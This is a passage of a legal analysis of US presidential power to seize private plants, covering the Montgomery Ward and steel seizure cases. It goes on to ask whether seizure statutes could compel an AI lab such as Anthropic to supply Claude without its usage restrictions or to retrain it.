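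The Army seized properties in nine cities on December 28. It had to impound the company's records and dismiss store managers and senior supervisors. It also took some properties that had no labor dispute, because the others could not operate without them. Its officers dealt with disputes that had little to do with military supply, such as whether the union could use bulletin boards and whether the Army should tell the union what each employee earned. They asked the labor agencies and the Justice Department for rulings, and then gave the union the pay information.

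The Army put off the union's main demands for months to avoid weakening the government's case in a lawsuit over the seizure. After an appeals court approved the seizure in June 1945, disputes over the company's revenues caused further delays. The Army wanted to leave when the war ended, but the Labor Department and the Attorney General kept it there until October 18. By then most of the union's demands were in effect.

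### How the courts treated owners

Owners who sued rarely got their plants back. In an early case in 1944, the radio-tube maker Ken-Rad, of Owensboro, Kentucky, asked a federal court to order the Army out of its plant. The Army had seized the plant after the company refused to carry out a War Labor Board wage order. The court ruled against Ken-Rad and held that the seizure was proper with or without express authority from Congress. Ken-Rad could not argue, as Montgomery Ward did a few months later, that it did not manufacture anything useful in war, because it plainly did.

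Ward's lawyers argued that a retailer was not a "plant, mine, or facility equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of goods for the war. In his legal opinion for the first seizure, Biddle had avoided examining those words closely. He stressed that farmers depended on Ward's supplies, that one of its divisions made aircraft parts, and that the company had called itself essential to the war when it wanted priority ratings for scarce goods. He added that in wartime the President could act under the Constitution alone to keep labor disputes from seriously disrupting the war effort.

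The government asked a court to rule that the second seizure was lawful. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, it argued that Ward's disputes had caused strikes that could spread to essential industries. The judge ruled against the government on both statutory and constitutional grounds, but left the Army in place during the appeal. A divided Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, reversed. The majority held that "production" included handling and transporting goods, so a company that only distributed them could still be seized. It did not have to decide the constitutional question.

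Ward's reading seems closer to ordinary English, since few people would say that a department store produces the shoes it sells. The majority's reading better suits the purpose of a wartime law, because goods stuck in a warehouse help no one. Waxman and Weitzman think the government would probably have won in the Supreme Court too. But the Army returned the properties at 11:59 p.m. the day before the government filed its response there. On November 5 the Court set aside the appeals court's judgment and ordered the case dismissed as moot, so the broad reading of "production" does not bind any court today.

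## What a court could review: the steel seizure case and after

The Supreme Court never decided the Montgomery Ward case, so it did not rule on whether a President could lawfully seize private plants until *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* in 1952. President Harry Truman lost that case six to three, largely because he had seized most of the country's steel mills without using any of the laws that allowed seizure. Several justices discussed those laws, and one thought Truman could have used the Selective Service Act.

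### From the strike notice to the ruling

In late 1951 the steel companies and their workers could not agree on a new contract. American troops were fighting in Korea, and the government was trying to hold down both wages and prices. In December Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, which could only recommend terms, and the union postponed its strike for 99 days in all. The union accepted the board's recommendations in March 1952, but the companies would not pay the higher wages without a large increase in steel prices. The union then called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9.

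A few hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Secretary of Commerce Charles Sawyer to take possession of most of the mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to run them for the government, and the order let the companies keep paying dividends. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and later wrote that Congress could reject it, but Congress took no action.

The companies obeyed Sawyer "under protest" and sued him. Lawyers for two of them reached a judge's door 27 minutes after Truman finished announcing the seizure on television, but another judge refused them a temporary restraining order the next day. The case then went to Judge David Pine. The ABA Journal article *April 8, 1952* recounts that the government claimed unlimited power in an emergency. Pine rejected the claim and issued an injunction on April 30, but an appeals court suspended it the same day. The Supreme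 Court heard the case on May 12 and ruled for the companies on June 2, after the government had held their mills for 55 days.

### Why Truman used none of the seizure laws

The Saturday Evening Post's *American Hitler* (2022) lists the Selective Service Act among three options Truman considered. Another was the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law that let the President ask a court to delay a strike for up to 80 days. Truman thought this would be unfair to the union, which had already waited longer than that. Taft-Hartley also did not allow seizure, and Congress had voted down an amendment to add it.

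The DPA still allowed the government to requisition property in 1952, but the government's lawyers called that route "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming for the crisis which was at hand". To take land and buildings, the government would have had to bring condemnation proceedings in court, and the strike was only hours away.

Truman relied on his constitutional powers alone to seize the steel mills. The Justice Department had two doubts about section 18 of the Selective Service Act, today's section 3816. The section did not mention strikes, and the government bought finished tanks and shells rather than steel, so the steel companies had no government orders to refuse. Defense officials also thought its procedure too slow. The government did not rely on the wartime seizure power or the Navy statute either, although the war with Japan did not formally end until April 28.

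Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the power to seize the mills had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. The government admitted it had not met the conditions of the DPA or the Selective Service Act. On the Constitution, Black wrote that taking private property to keep labor disputes from stopping production was a job for lawmakers, even in wartime. He did not doubt that Congress could authorize such a seizure.

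### What the justices made of the Selective Service Act

Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman for a narrower reason. He thought a President might have power to act alone in a grave emergency, but had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down for that kind of emergency. The Selective Service Act contained one, and the government had not tried to follow it.

In a footnote, Clark described how the government could have done so. It could have ordered the steel it needed directly from the mills and told them to ship it to the makers of tanks, planes and ammunition. A strike would have left the companies unable to fill those orders, and Clark pointed out that this would be enough to allow seizure because the 1948 law covers failures as well as refusals. He added that the President could seize a plant even if the orders did not cover its whole capacity.

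Clark also thought the procedure could be fast. On September 13, 1918, the War Department served a compulsory order on an enameling company in McKees Rocks, Pennsylvania, and seized its plant the same day. It also seized the Smith & Wesson plant that day, after the company failed to deliver under an order issued the week before. This weakens Attorney General Biddle's claim that no statute supported the Smith & Wesson seizure. The dispute with Smith & Wesson was over labor relations, but the department seems to have placed an order and then relied on the company's failure to fill it.

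The footnote would help the government today. Steel is an ordinary civilian product, yet Clark assumed that the government could order it under the 1948 law. That fits the view that "exclusively" in that law describes the purchase, not the goods. But no other justice joined his opinion, and his comments on the section do not bind any court.

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, saw the same law as support for Truman. Congress had let the President seize a plant for failing to fill one government contract, so Vinson argued, with some force, that it could hardly have meant to forbid seizure when the whole country's steel production was about to stop. But Justice Felix Frankfurter counted at least 16 laws since 1916 that authorized seizures, and Congress had attached limits to every one. If a President could seize plants without a statute whenever the need was great enough,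 those limits would not apply when they mattered most.

### The return to section 18

After losing, the administration turned to section 18 but never seized a mill under it. The government returned the mills on the afternoon of the ruling, and the workers went on strike within hours. On June 10 Truman asked Congress for a new seizure law. In the speech, published by the Truman Library (1952), he said the two main possibilities were government operation and a Taft-Hartley injunction, and that he could use only the injunction on his own authority. He did not mention section 18. The Senate rejected his proposal 47 to 32 and asked him to use Taft-Hartley instead.

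Two days after the speech, the government began ordering steel directly from the companies, much as Clark had suggested. Truman had not mentioned the section, perhaps because he could not seize the companies' mills for failing to fill orders they had not yet received. He may also have wanted Congress to share the responsibility.

By July 19 the press expected Truman to invoke section 18 within a week. The Army closed its largest shell plant on July 22 for lack of steel, and two days later the companies and the union settled at the White House. The threat of a seizure with a firmer legal basis probably helped, but the government had also offered the companies a higher steel price, and smaller steelmakers were making their own deals with the union. Because the strike ended before Truman invoked section 18, no court decided whether a company "fails" to fill an order when its workers walk out.

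### Jackson's three categories

Courts have since relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion than on Black's. Jackson sorted a President's actions by their relation to what Congress had done:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the President has his own powers plus all that Congress can delegate.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
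- If the action conflicts with the will of Congress, the President has only his own constitutional powers, minus any that Congress has over the subject.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had already provided other ways to deal with such a shortage, including seizing plants that refused orders. As Attorney General in 1941, he had defended Roosevelt's seizure of North American Aviation, and Vinson quoted his old arguments against him. Jackson replied that North American had binding defense contracts and had all but consented to the takeover. In any case, he would not let his "earlier partisan advocacy" bind him as a judge.

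If the President took a battery maker's plant after the company refused a valid order, he would be acting with Congress's authority. Jackson wrote that such a seizure would be supported by "the strongest of presumptions and the widest latitude of judicial interpretation." If the President skipped one of the statute's conditions, his position would be much like Truman's. The government could still claim an independent constitutional power, but that claim would be hard to make over a late shipment of batteries. Justice Harold Burton left open whether a President would have such a power during an invasion.

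### What an owner could argue today

An owner's best strategy is therefore to show that the government failed to meet one of the statute's conditions. The owner would probably sue the secretary running the plant, as the steel companies sued Sawyer, because courts are very reluctant to issue orders to a President personally.

Courts usually decide for themselves what a statute means and whether officials took the steps it requires. They defer much more to judgments the statute leaves to the President. In *Dalton v. Specter* (1994), for example, the Supreme Court refused to review a President's decision to close the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard, because Congress had left the choice to his discretion. The table applies that distinction to the three seizure statutes.

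| Ground | What the owner would argue | How far a court would probably review it |
|---|---|---|
| No valid order | The order did not cite the Selective Service Act, or the official who placed it had no authority | Closely, since the documents should settle it |
| No refusal | The company gave the order priority and was delivering | Closely on what the company did; very little on how soon delivery was "possible", which the 1948 law lets the President decide |
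| Wrong goods | Congress never authorized the purchase exclusively for the armed forces, or the order was for a service | Closely on what the law covers; very little on whether prompt delivery serves national security |
| Wrong plant | Under the wartime power, the plant does not make military supplies and could not readily be converted | Closely on what the plant makes now; lightly on conversion, which depends on the department head's opinion |
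| No war | The country was not at war and, under the wartime power, war was not imminent | Closely on what "war" means; lightly on the facts |
| No notice to Congress | The order exceeded $25 million and the government did not wait 60 days | Closely, since the question is one of amounts and dates |

The government might object that the notice requirement protects Congress and that a private company therefore cannot enforce it. That objection is weak because the company would lose its plant for refusing an order that the President had no power to place.

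A company has the best chance of winning on grounds it can prove with documents. An argument that the Army did not need the batteries quickly would almost certainly fail. The company's chances on the definition of the goods fall in between, because a court would interpret the word "exclusively" itself but might accept the Pentagon's account of why it was buying them.

### Reviewing a claim of war

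Whether a court would review a claim that war is imminent is the hardest of these questions to predict. The closest precedent, *Martin v. Mott* (1827), favors the government. A New York militiaman had ignored a call to serve in the War of 1812, under a law that let the President call out the militia when there was "imminent danger of invasion". The Supreme Court held that the President alone decided whether the danger existed.

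Other cases allow some review. The dissent in *Youngstown* cited *Mitchell v. Harmony* (1852), in which the Court upheld a judgment against an Army officer who had seized a wagon train during the Mexican War, because no emergency justified the seizure. It also cited *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), in which the Court let Texas oil producers challenge a governor who had used troops to limit their output. The Court accepted that a governor has a "range of honest judgment" in an emergency, but held that courts can decide whether he has gone beyond it. In 2025 a federal appeals court used the same phrase when it reviewed President Trump's decision to send the National Guard to Los Angeles. It deferred heavily to his findings but rejected the government's claim that courts could not review them at all.

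Even Vinson, who would have upheld the steel seizure, was willing to assume that a court could look behind a President's finding of an emergency. He accepted Truman's finding because the evidence for it was strong and the companies had not contested it. The Secretary of Defense had sworn that 84 percent of the country's output of certain alloy steels went into military goods. In a dispute over imminent war, a court would probably accept a finding backed by evidence that strong, such as intelligence about an enemy's preparations, but it might not accept an assertion made without evidence in a calm period.

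The government also argued that because Truman had lawfully sent troops to Korea, he could seize the means to supply them. Jackson found it alarming that a President could "vastly enlarge his mastery over the internal affairs of the country" by committing forces abroad. The wartime and Navy powers could have this effect, since a President who starts a conflict may meet the condition for seizing plants. Congress granted those powers, whereas Truman had no statute authorizing his seizure, but a court that shared Jackson's concern could still read the word "war" narrowly.

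### The major questions doctrine

An owner could also ask the court to read the seizure statutes narrowly under the major questions doctrine. Courts applying it expect Congress to speak clearly before they accept that it gave the executive a power of vast economic or political importance. Jackson would have given the President the benefit of the doubt about what a seizure law allowed, but a court applying the doctrine resolves serious doubt against the government.

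The major questions doctrine came up in the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), which struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 law on international economic emergencies. According to Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), the main issue was whether a power to "regulate" imports included a power to tax them. Six justices decided that it did not. But only three of the six relied on the doctrine, as King, Farah and Clark reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* (2026).

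The government has a good answer if challengers use the doctrine broadly against seizure. The 1977 law lists nine things the President may do, and the Supreme Court Case Tracker notes that tariffs are not among them. But Congress wrote seizure into section 3816, which lets the President "take immediate possession" of a plant, and into the two wartime statutes, so a court could not reasonably hold that Congress had failed to mention it.

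Express words establish that the power exists, though, not how far it extends. Rozenshtein makes a similar point about the DPA in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026). Rozenshtein argues that Congress clearly meant that law to compel companies, but that an order becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to products a company already sells. Under the seizure statutes, taking one battery factory would hardly raise a major question. Taking every company in an industry might, and so might applying a word such as "plant" or "articles" to something the 1948 Congress could not have had in mind. The Supreme Court has been suspicious when officials claimed sweeping new powers under old and rarely used laws, and section 3816 is old and rarely used. The government would reply that Congress often gives Presidents broad military powers on purpose.

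An owner would do better to argue first from the ordinary meaning of the text and then from the doctrine. In the tariff case, the textual argument won six votes and the doctrinal one won three.

### Refusing, or complying under protest

A company that believes an order is invalid still has to decide whether to comply before a court rules. If it refuses, it could lose its plant at once, and its executives could face prison. If a court later holds that the order was invalid, refusing it was not a crime. But if the order was valid, the refusal meets the one condition for seizure that depends on the company alone.

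A company is usually safer complying under protest and suing. Rozenshtein expects a lab facing a DPA order to do this and to ask immediately for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days. The case for complying is even stronger under section 3816. A company that gives the order priority and delivers on time has neither refused nor failed, so the President has no power under that section to take its plant. The company should state in writing that it is acting only because the law compels it, and should avoid attaching conditions, which could turn its compliance into a refusal. Compliance would protect it less in wartime, because the Navy statute's requisition clause does not require a refusal.

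The steel companies also acted under protest, but they had no order to fill, and the government already had their mills when they sued. Their experience suggests that a court may not provide relief quickly. They failed to get a restraining order, and the injunction they won three weeks later had no practical effect while the appeals continued.

A company that sues would also have to show that money could not make up for its losses. The steel companies showed this partly because the seizure had no basis in statute. Black noted that earlier cases cast doubt on whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and that the damage to a going business would be hard to measure. Under section 3816 the government must pay for the goods and pay rent on any plant it takes, so it would argue that the company can wait for its money. A battery maker might struggle to rebut that argument.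 A company that objected to how the military would use its product would have a stronger claim, because payment would not undo the use.

The court would also weigh the public interest. Frankfurter refused to let the need for steel defeat the companies' request. He reasoned that a government that seizes plants will always claim an urgent public need, and that courts accepting this claim would never examine whether a seizure was legal. But in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training largely because the military's needs outweighed the likely harm to marine mammals. A judge today would probably hesitate to stop deliveries to troops in combat unless the order had an obvious flaw, such as the government's failure to notify Congress.

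Many companies would give in before reaching that stage. Rozenshtein points out that the Pentagon does not have to win in court if its threat is credible enough to change a company's behavior. A company with a good legal argument may still decide that suing its largest customer would cost more than complying with the order.

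## Whether such an order could be placed with an AI lab

In February 2026 the Pentagon warned Anthropic, the lab behind the Claude models, that it might use the DPA to get Claude without the company's limits on military use. Anthropic still refused. The DPA does not authorize seizure, so the government would need a valid order under one of the three seizure statutes before it could take over a lab's property. Congress wrote those statutes for goods, but much of what an AI lab sells is a service.

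### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts of the dispute. In March 2025 the military began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and that July Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military work were looser than the commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

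In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous lethal decisions and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that Congress had not written surveillance law with AI in mind. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language.

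Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Otherwise, the Pentagon would label the company a supply chain risk and cut it off, or might instead use the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the Pentagon would be calling the company a danger to national security in one case and essential to it in the other.

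Amodei refused on February 26, and the government carried out the first threat. President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He also announced that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services to the Pentagon for up to six months. The announcement cited no law that would have required Anthropic to comply, although this wording sounds like a mandatory order. The formal designations followed in early March, under two different laws.

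Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that the first designation did not fit the law it was issued under. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation 2–1. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the second designation rested on a broader 2018 law, which does not require a bad motive.

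On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case. The exclusion remains in effect. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude in its classified work.

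The designation would make a mandatory order to Anthropic awkward. Section 3816 requires the Secretary of Defense to find that prompt delivery serves national security, but Hegseth has formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems is a significant supply chain risk. A court would probably defer to a new finding, but Anthropic could use the earlier determination to argue that the order was meant as punishment. Other labs have no such designation to cite. A reversal of Anthropic's designation is still conceivable, because several agencies have been working with the company on its Mythos model since April.

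### Articles, products and services

The DPA expressly covers services. The Selective Service power covers "articles or materials", and the wartime power covers "products or materials". A lab usually runs its model on computers it controls and sends answers to customers over the internet, which most people would call a service.

Some critics doubt that even the DPA fits AI well. Mehra (2025) argues in *Executive Orders on AI* that Congress meant the DPA for the supply of tangible goods in a crisis. Mehra was criticizing President Joe Biden's use of the DPA to make labs report on their training runs and model weights. The argument is weaker against an order for a lab's ordinary services, because the DPA's text mentions services and, as Rozenshtein notes, agencies already use priority orders for software and information technology. It is much stronger against section 3816, which does not mention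 services.

An order for a model would have to be for something concrete, which could be a copy of the weights, access to the model through an interface, or time on the lab's computers. Some of these fit the word "articles" much better than others.

A copy of the weights is the strongest candidate for such an order because it is a finished thing that the lab can hand over. The military already receives something close to this. Judge Lin found that Anthropic's role in putting Claude on military systems ends once it has provided the model to the Pentagon or a contractor. The model then stays fixed, and Anthropic cannot alter it or shut it down. A hard drive containing the weights would be a physical object, and it would be odd if the law applied to the drive but not to the same file sent over a network.

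The company would answer that in 1948 an "article" meant a physical object, and that the drive is only packaging. It could also point out that the DPA, which Congress passed two years later, originally defined "materials" to include technical information and processes. Section 3816 has no such definition, which suggests that Congress was thinking of physical supplies.

**Access through an interface** is a service in almost any ordinary sense. The government's best argument is that section 3816 treats a facility as capable if it is "producing or furnishing" the goods, so the law covers suppliers as well as makers. But a supplier still has to furnish articles. The government might instead order what the model produces, such as a finished program for scheduling aircraft repairs. A program delivered as a file could be called an article about as plausibly as the weights could. Such an order would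 help with work the military can specify in advance, but it would not give an analyst a model to question during an operation.

**Computing time** fits worst, since the customer only gets the use of someone else's machines. The chips are articles, but an AI lab usually buys or rents them rather than making them. The government could compare a data center to a power station and argue that computing is its product. Courts have disagreed about whether electricity counts as goods, so this argument has some chance, though it is stronger under the word "products" than under "articles".

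### How other federal laws classify software

Other federal laws differ on whether software is an article. The precedent most favorable to a lab is *ClearCorrect v. International Trade Commission* (2015). A company in Pakistan made digital models of patients' teeth and sent them over the internet to its American affiliate in Texas, which used them to make dental aligners. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent and some trade cases, held that the files were not "articles" under the Tariff Act of 1930 because the word meant material things. The court relied partly on dictionaries from the period, and a court interpreting the 1948 law would probably do the same. One judge dissented, arguing that a law against unfair trade should cover new forms of trade.

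The Labor Department took the opposite view in 2006. A law to help workers displaced by foreign trade covered only those whose employers made an "article". After laid-off software workers sued, the department accepted that software could qualify even if it was not supplied on a disk. "Article" can evidently include a file when that suits a law's purpose, and the government would argue that supplying the armed forces is such a purpose.

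Federal tax rules make a distinction that would suit section 3816 fairly well. They treat the transfer of a copy of a program as the transfer of a "copyrighted article", while rules adopted in January 2025 class on-demand access over a network as a service. Under that approach, a copy of the model's weights would count as an article, but access through an interface would not. The export control rules are less helpful because they define a commodity as any article, material or supply "except technology and software". The government could argue that the exception would be unnecessary unless software were normally an article, and a lab could answer that the rules plainly treat software and articles as different things.

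The law most favorable to the government is the 2018 supply chain act that the D.C. Circuit applied to Claude. It expressly defines "covered article" to include software and cloud computing services. But the term is that broad only because Congress defined it that way, and Congress has never written a similar definition for section 3816.

A court could reasonably decide either way on whether section 3816 covers model weights. The text slightly favors the lab, while the statute's purpose favors the government. The government would have an easier case under the wartime power, which covers "products or materials", because people commonly call software a product. Judge Lin described Claude as Anthropic's "signature commercial product". The phrase "products or materials" comes from the 1916 law, but Congress enacted the current section in 1993, when software was already a large industry. Under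 either statute, an order for access or computing time would probably fail. A lab that refused such an order could face an injunction or prosecution under the DPA, but probably not seizure.

The Navy statute could apply to some uses of AI in wartime. It covers equipment for ships and airplanes and anything required to produce them. A model that steers a naval drone could count as equipment, and a model that shipyard engineers rely on could count as something required for production. It would be much harder to argue that the statute covers a general-purpose chatbot for Navy offices.

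### A model sold to everyone

Section 3816 also requires Congress to have authorized the procurement "exclusively for the use of the armed forces". If this means that the goods themselves must be only for the armed forces, the section clearly doesn't cover a model that anyone can subscribe to. It might not even cover Claude Gov, because in August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply it to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts.

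The word seems more likely to describe the purchase. If it does, the model's civilian customers do not matter, and the government would have to show two things about its own purchase.

First, Congress must have authorized the purchase. A model bought with research money that Congress had authorized for military AI should qualify. An order for subscriptions bought with general operating funds would be harder to defend, as would an order for ordinary supplies. A lab would have a stronger objection than a battery maker, because an annual defense act is likely to mention AI as a field of research, and authorizing money to study a technology does not clearly authorize buying a particular company's product.

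Second, the purchase must be for the armed forces alone. An order for the Army would qualify, but an order for the whole federal government would not, because it would cover agencies outside the armed forces, such as the Central Intelligence Agency and the Department of Homeland Security. The government therefore could not use section 3816 to order a model for a civilian agency to monitor Americans, whatever the lab's terms allowed. Ordering a model for the Army and then sharing it with the Federal Bureau of Investigation would also be risky, since the lab could cite the sharing as evidence that the purchase was never for the armed forces alone.

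Contractors are a harder case, because the Pentagon wanted its "all lawful uses" clause to cover them too. A contractor that uses the model to build the Army's radios is arguably using it for the Army. If it also used the model to design radios for hikers, the purchase would no longer be for the Army's exclusive use.

Nuclear weapons work may be the easiest case for the government. The section in the U.S. Code adds "or for the use of the Atomic Energy Commission" after the words about the armed forces, and it is unclear whether "exclusively" also applies to that phrase. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that looks after nuclear warheads, was already funding work that used Claude when it told its teams to pause in March 2026. An order for a model to support that work would raise fewer questions about exclusivity than one for the Pentagon's general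 AI platform.

The wartime power has no exclusivity requirement, so if the country were at war or war were imminent, the government could order a commercial model as a "necessary" product.

### Existing products and new ones

The government also has to show that it may order the particular model it wants. Lawyers who have studied the DPA disagree about whether the government can use it to order something a company doesn't already sell. James Baker, a former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whom Rozenshtein quotes, notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security think it can, but he argues that if Congress had meant this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The DPA lets the President require anyone he finds "capable" of performing an order to accept it, but does not specify whether a company is capable of making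 something it has never made.

The seizure statutes are clearer than the DPA about orders for new products. Section 3816 covers facilities that their owners could readily convert, so Congress plainly expected some companies to receive orders for things they had never sold. Under section 4882, an order may cover products "usually produced or capable of being produced" by the recipient, and the second phrase would be redundant if it meant the same as the first. A lab could therefore lose the argument that the government has ordered a new product, though that argument might succeed under the DPA.

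The DPAS regulation might restore some of the lab's grounds for refusing. By default, a company may reject a rated order if it is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or if the buyer will not accept the company's regular terms of sale or payment. A lab that received a rated order under section 3816 could cite both grounds, since the DPA's rules generally carry over. But the Commerce Department can override both grounds, and an administration determined enough to threaten a seizure would surely have it do so. A lab that had relied on them would at least have a good defense against the charge that it "willfully" refused the order before Commerce stepped in.

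Under both statutes, an order also depends on the recipient's facility or its ability to produce. A lab that trains models in its own data center clearly operates a facility that can produce them. A lab that rents its computers could argue that the cloud company operates the facility. The government would answer that the lab directs the work, much as a manufacturer operates a factory it leases. That answer is probably enough to support an order, but it doesn't settle what the government could take if the lab refused.

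### Priority access to an existing model

The easiest order to justify under the DPA would require Anthropic to answer the Army's requests to Claude before those of civilian customers at busy times. The Army would get the same service as other customers, only sooner, and Rozenshtein treats the government's power to require this as well established.

The order would probably be invalid under section 3816 and doubtful under section 4882, because both statutes cover goods. The Army could avoid this problem by asking for a copy of the weights, but priority over other customers would then be of little use. A battery maker has to stop filling the toolmaker's order to fill the Army's, whereas a lab can copy a file without delaying anyone. A lab's scarce resource is compute, so the government would want priority for access and computing time, but the seizure statutes seem to cover neither.

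A lab would also have more reason to resist handing over a copy of its model than to resist giving the Army's requests priority. It would lose control of the copy, which someone could steal from the government. If the lab offered access instead, the Army could treat that as a refusal, because the section requires the company to furnish the kind of article ordered. An order worth more than $25 million would also require notice to Congress and a 60-day wait.

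### The same model without usage restrictions

In February 2026, the Pentagon asked for the same Claude without the contract terms on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Whether that would be a new product depends on whether the terms are part of the product. Anthropic could argue that they are, because it sells Claude only with those limits. The government could answer that the weights and capabilities would be identical.

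Under the DPA, the government could call the order a priority order for an existing product on different terms, or it could use the power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the President thinks necessary. Charlie Bullock, who has written about how the DPA applies to AI systems, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agrees but thinks the breadth of the allocation clause arguably favors the government. The clause is almost never used now, so a court would have little precedent to rely on.

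The seizure statutes have no allocation clause, but the government may not need one. Section 3816 gives a company no right to decide how the armed forces use the goods. If Anthropic offered the weights only if the Army observed its two limits, it would probably be refusing the order, just like a battery maker that would sell its batteries only if they were kept out of certain weapons.

Anthropic would answer that software differs from batteries because companies nearly always license it, and the license determines what the customer has bought. A cheap student version of a program may contain the same code as the full version, yet people regard them as different products. That is a fair point about commerce, but section 3816 covers goods that a company is capable of producing, whether or not it sells them. Anthropic could produce Claude without the restrictions by leaving them out of the contract.

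Anthropic's position in court makes its argument harder to sustain. To rebut the claim that it might sabotage military systems, Anthropic showed that it cannot enforce its restrictions on military use by technical means or see how the Pentagon uses the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the restrictions "a purely contractual limit". That evidence helped Anthropic win there, but it also suggests that the restrictions are not part of the model. If the weights count as an article at all, the government would probably win on this point under section 3816, and more easily under section 4882 in wartime.

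The order might still not get the Army what it wants, because labs also train limits into their models. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix this. Claude Gov has fewer limits, but dropping the contract terms would not change what the model has learned to refuse.

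### A retrained model

The most demanding order would be for a version of Claude trained to help with tasks it now refuses. Anthropic would have to train a new model to replace the old one, which looks much more like making a new product than updating ordinary software. To justify such an order under the DPA, the government could rely on the definition of "services", which includes the development of critical technology. Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this argument, partly because of the major questions doctrine.

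Under section 3816, the case would depend on whether Anthropic's facilities could be "readily converted" to make the new model. The section leaves this to the President to determine, so a court would probably defer. The government could point out that Anthropic has produced special models for national security users with the same kind of computers and staff. The government would have a strong case if the work meant a few weeks of additional training on an existing model. If the lab had to build a model from scratch, which takes months, it could argue that its facilities could not be "readily" converted, even if the building and the computers stayed the same.

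Section 4882 is broader on this point because its clause on orders omits the word "readily". A lab might be "capable" of producing a product even if developing it would take a year. But the clause does not leave that question to the President, so a court could examine for itself what the lab was able to do.

The lab would also argue that the order is really for research, because the retrained Claude would not exist when the order was placed and most of what the government wants is the skilled work of engineers. The government would reply that every factory order requires work, and that it is ordering the finished model, not the engineers' time. That reply is sound for a radio battery made from a technical drawing, but it is less convincing when nobody knows how to specify the result precisely or whether the training will achieve it.

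That uncertainty makes such an order dangerous for a lab. If Anthropic accepted the order and tried in good faith to fill it, but its model still refused one request in twenty, the President could arguably seize its facilities under section 3816, which covers companies that fail to fill an order as well as those that refuse. Section 4882 probably would not allow the seizure.

The closest precedent for compelling technical work is the government's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. In one case a magistrate judge in New York refused, finding that the government wanted authority "that Congress chose not to confer". The government would have a stronger case under a seizure statute, since Congress did authorize compulsory orders. But as Rozenshtein observes,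 courts might still be reluctant to force a company to build something at odds with its own product.

The table shows the likely results for the three orders, provided that the government has followed the right procedure and, for the wartime power, that the country is at war or war is imminent.

| Order | DPA, Title I | Selective Service seizure power | Wartime seizure power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority access through an interface | Valid | Probably invalid, because access is a service | Doubtful, for the same reason |
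| The same model without usage restrictions, as a copy of the weights | Contested; the allocation clause may favor the government | Uncertain; depends mainly on whether the weights are an "article" and whether Congress authorized the purchase | Probably valid |
| A retrained model, delivered as weights | Doubtful | Doubtful; adds the questions of ready conversion and free speech | Uncertain; the text is broad, but the free speech question remains |

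### The First Amendment objection

A lab ordered to retrain its model could argue that the government was forcing it to speak. When a lab trains a model, it decides how the model should answer, what it should refuse and how it should explain itself. If those are editorial choices, an order to remove the model's objections to autonomous weapons would make the lab express values it rejects. Anthropic told the court in San Francisco that dropping its limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

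The Supreme Court has given this argument some support. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it recognized that social media companies can engage in protected expression when they use algorithms to select and arrange posts. In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), it held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples, because the sites would be the designer's own expression. A lab would argue that the order likewise forces it to create something expressive.

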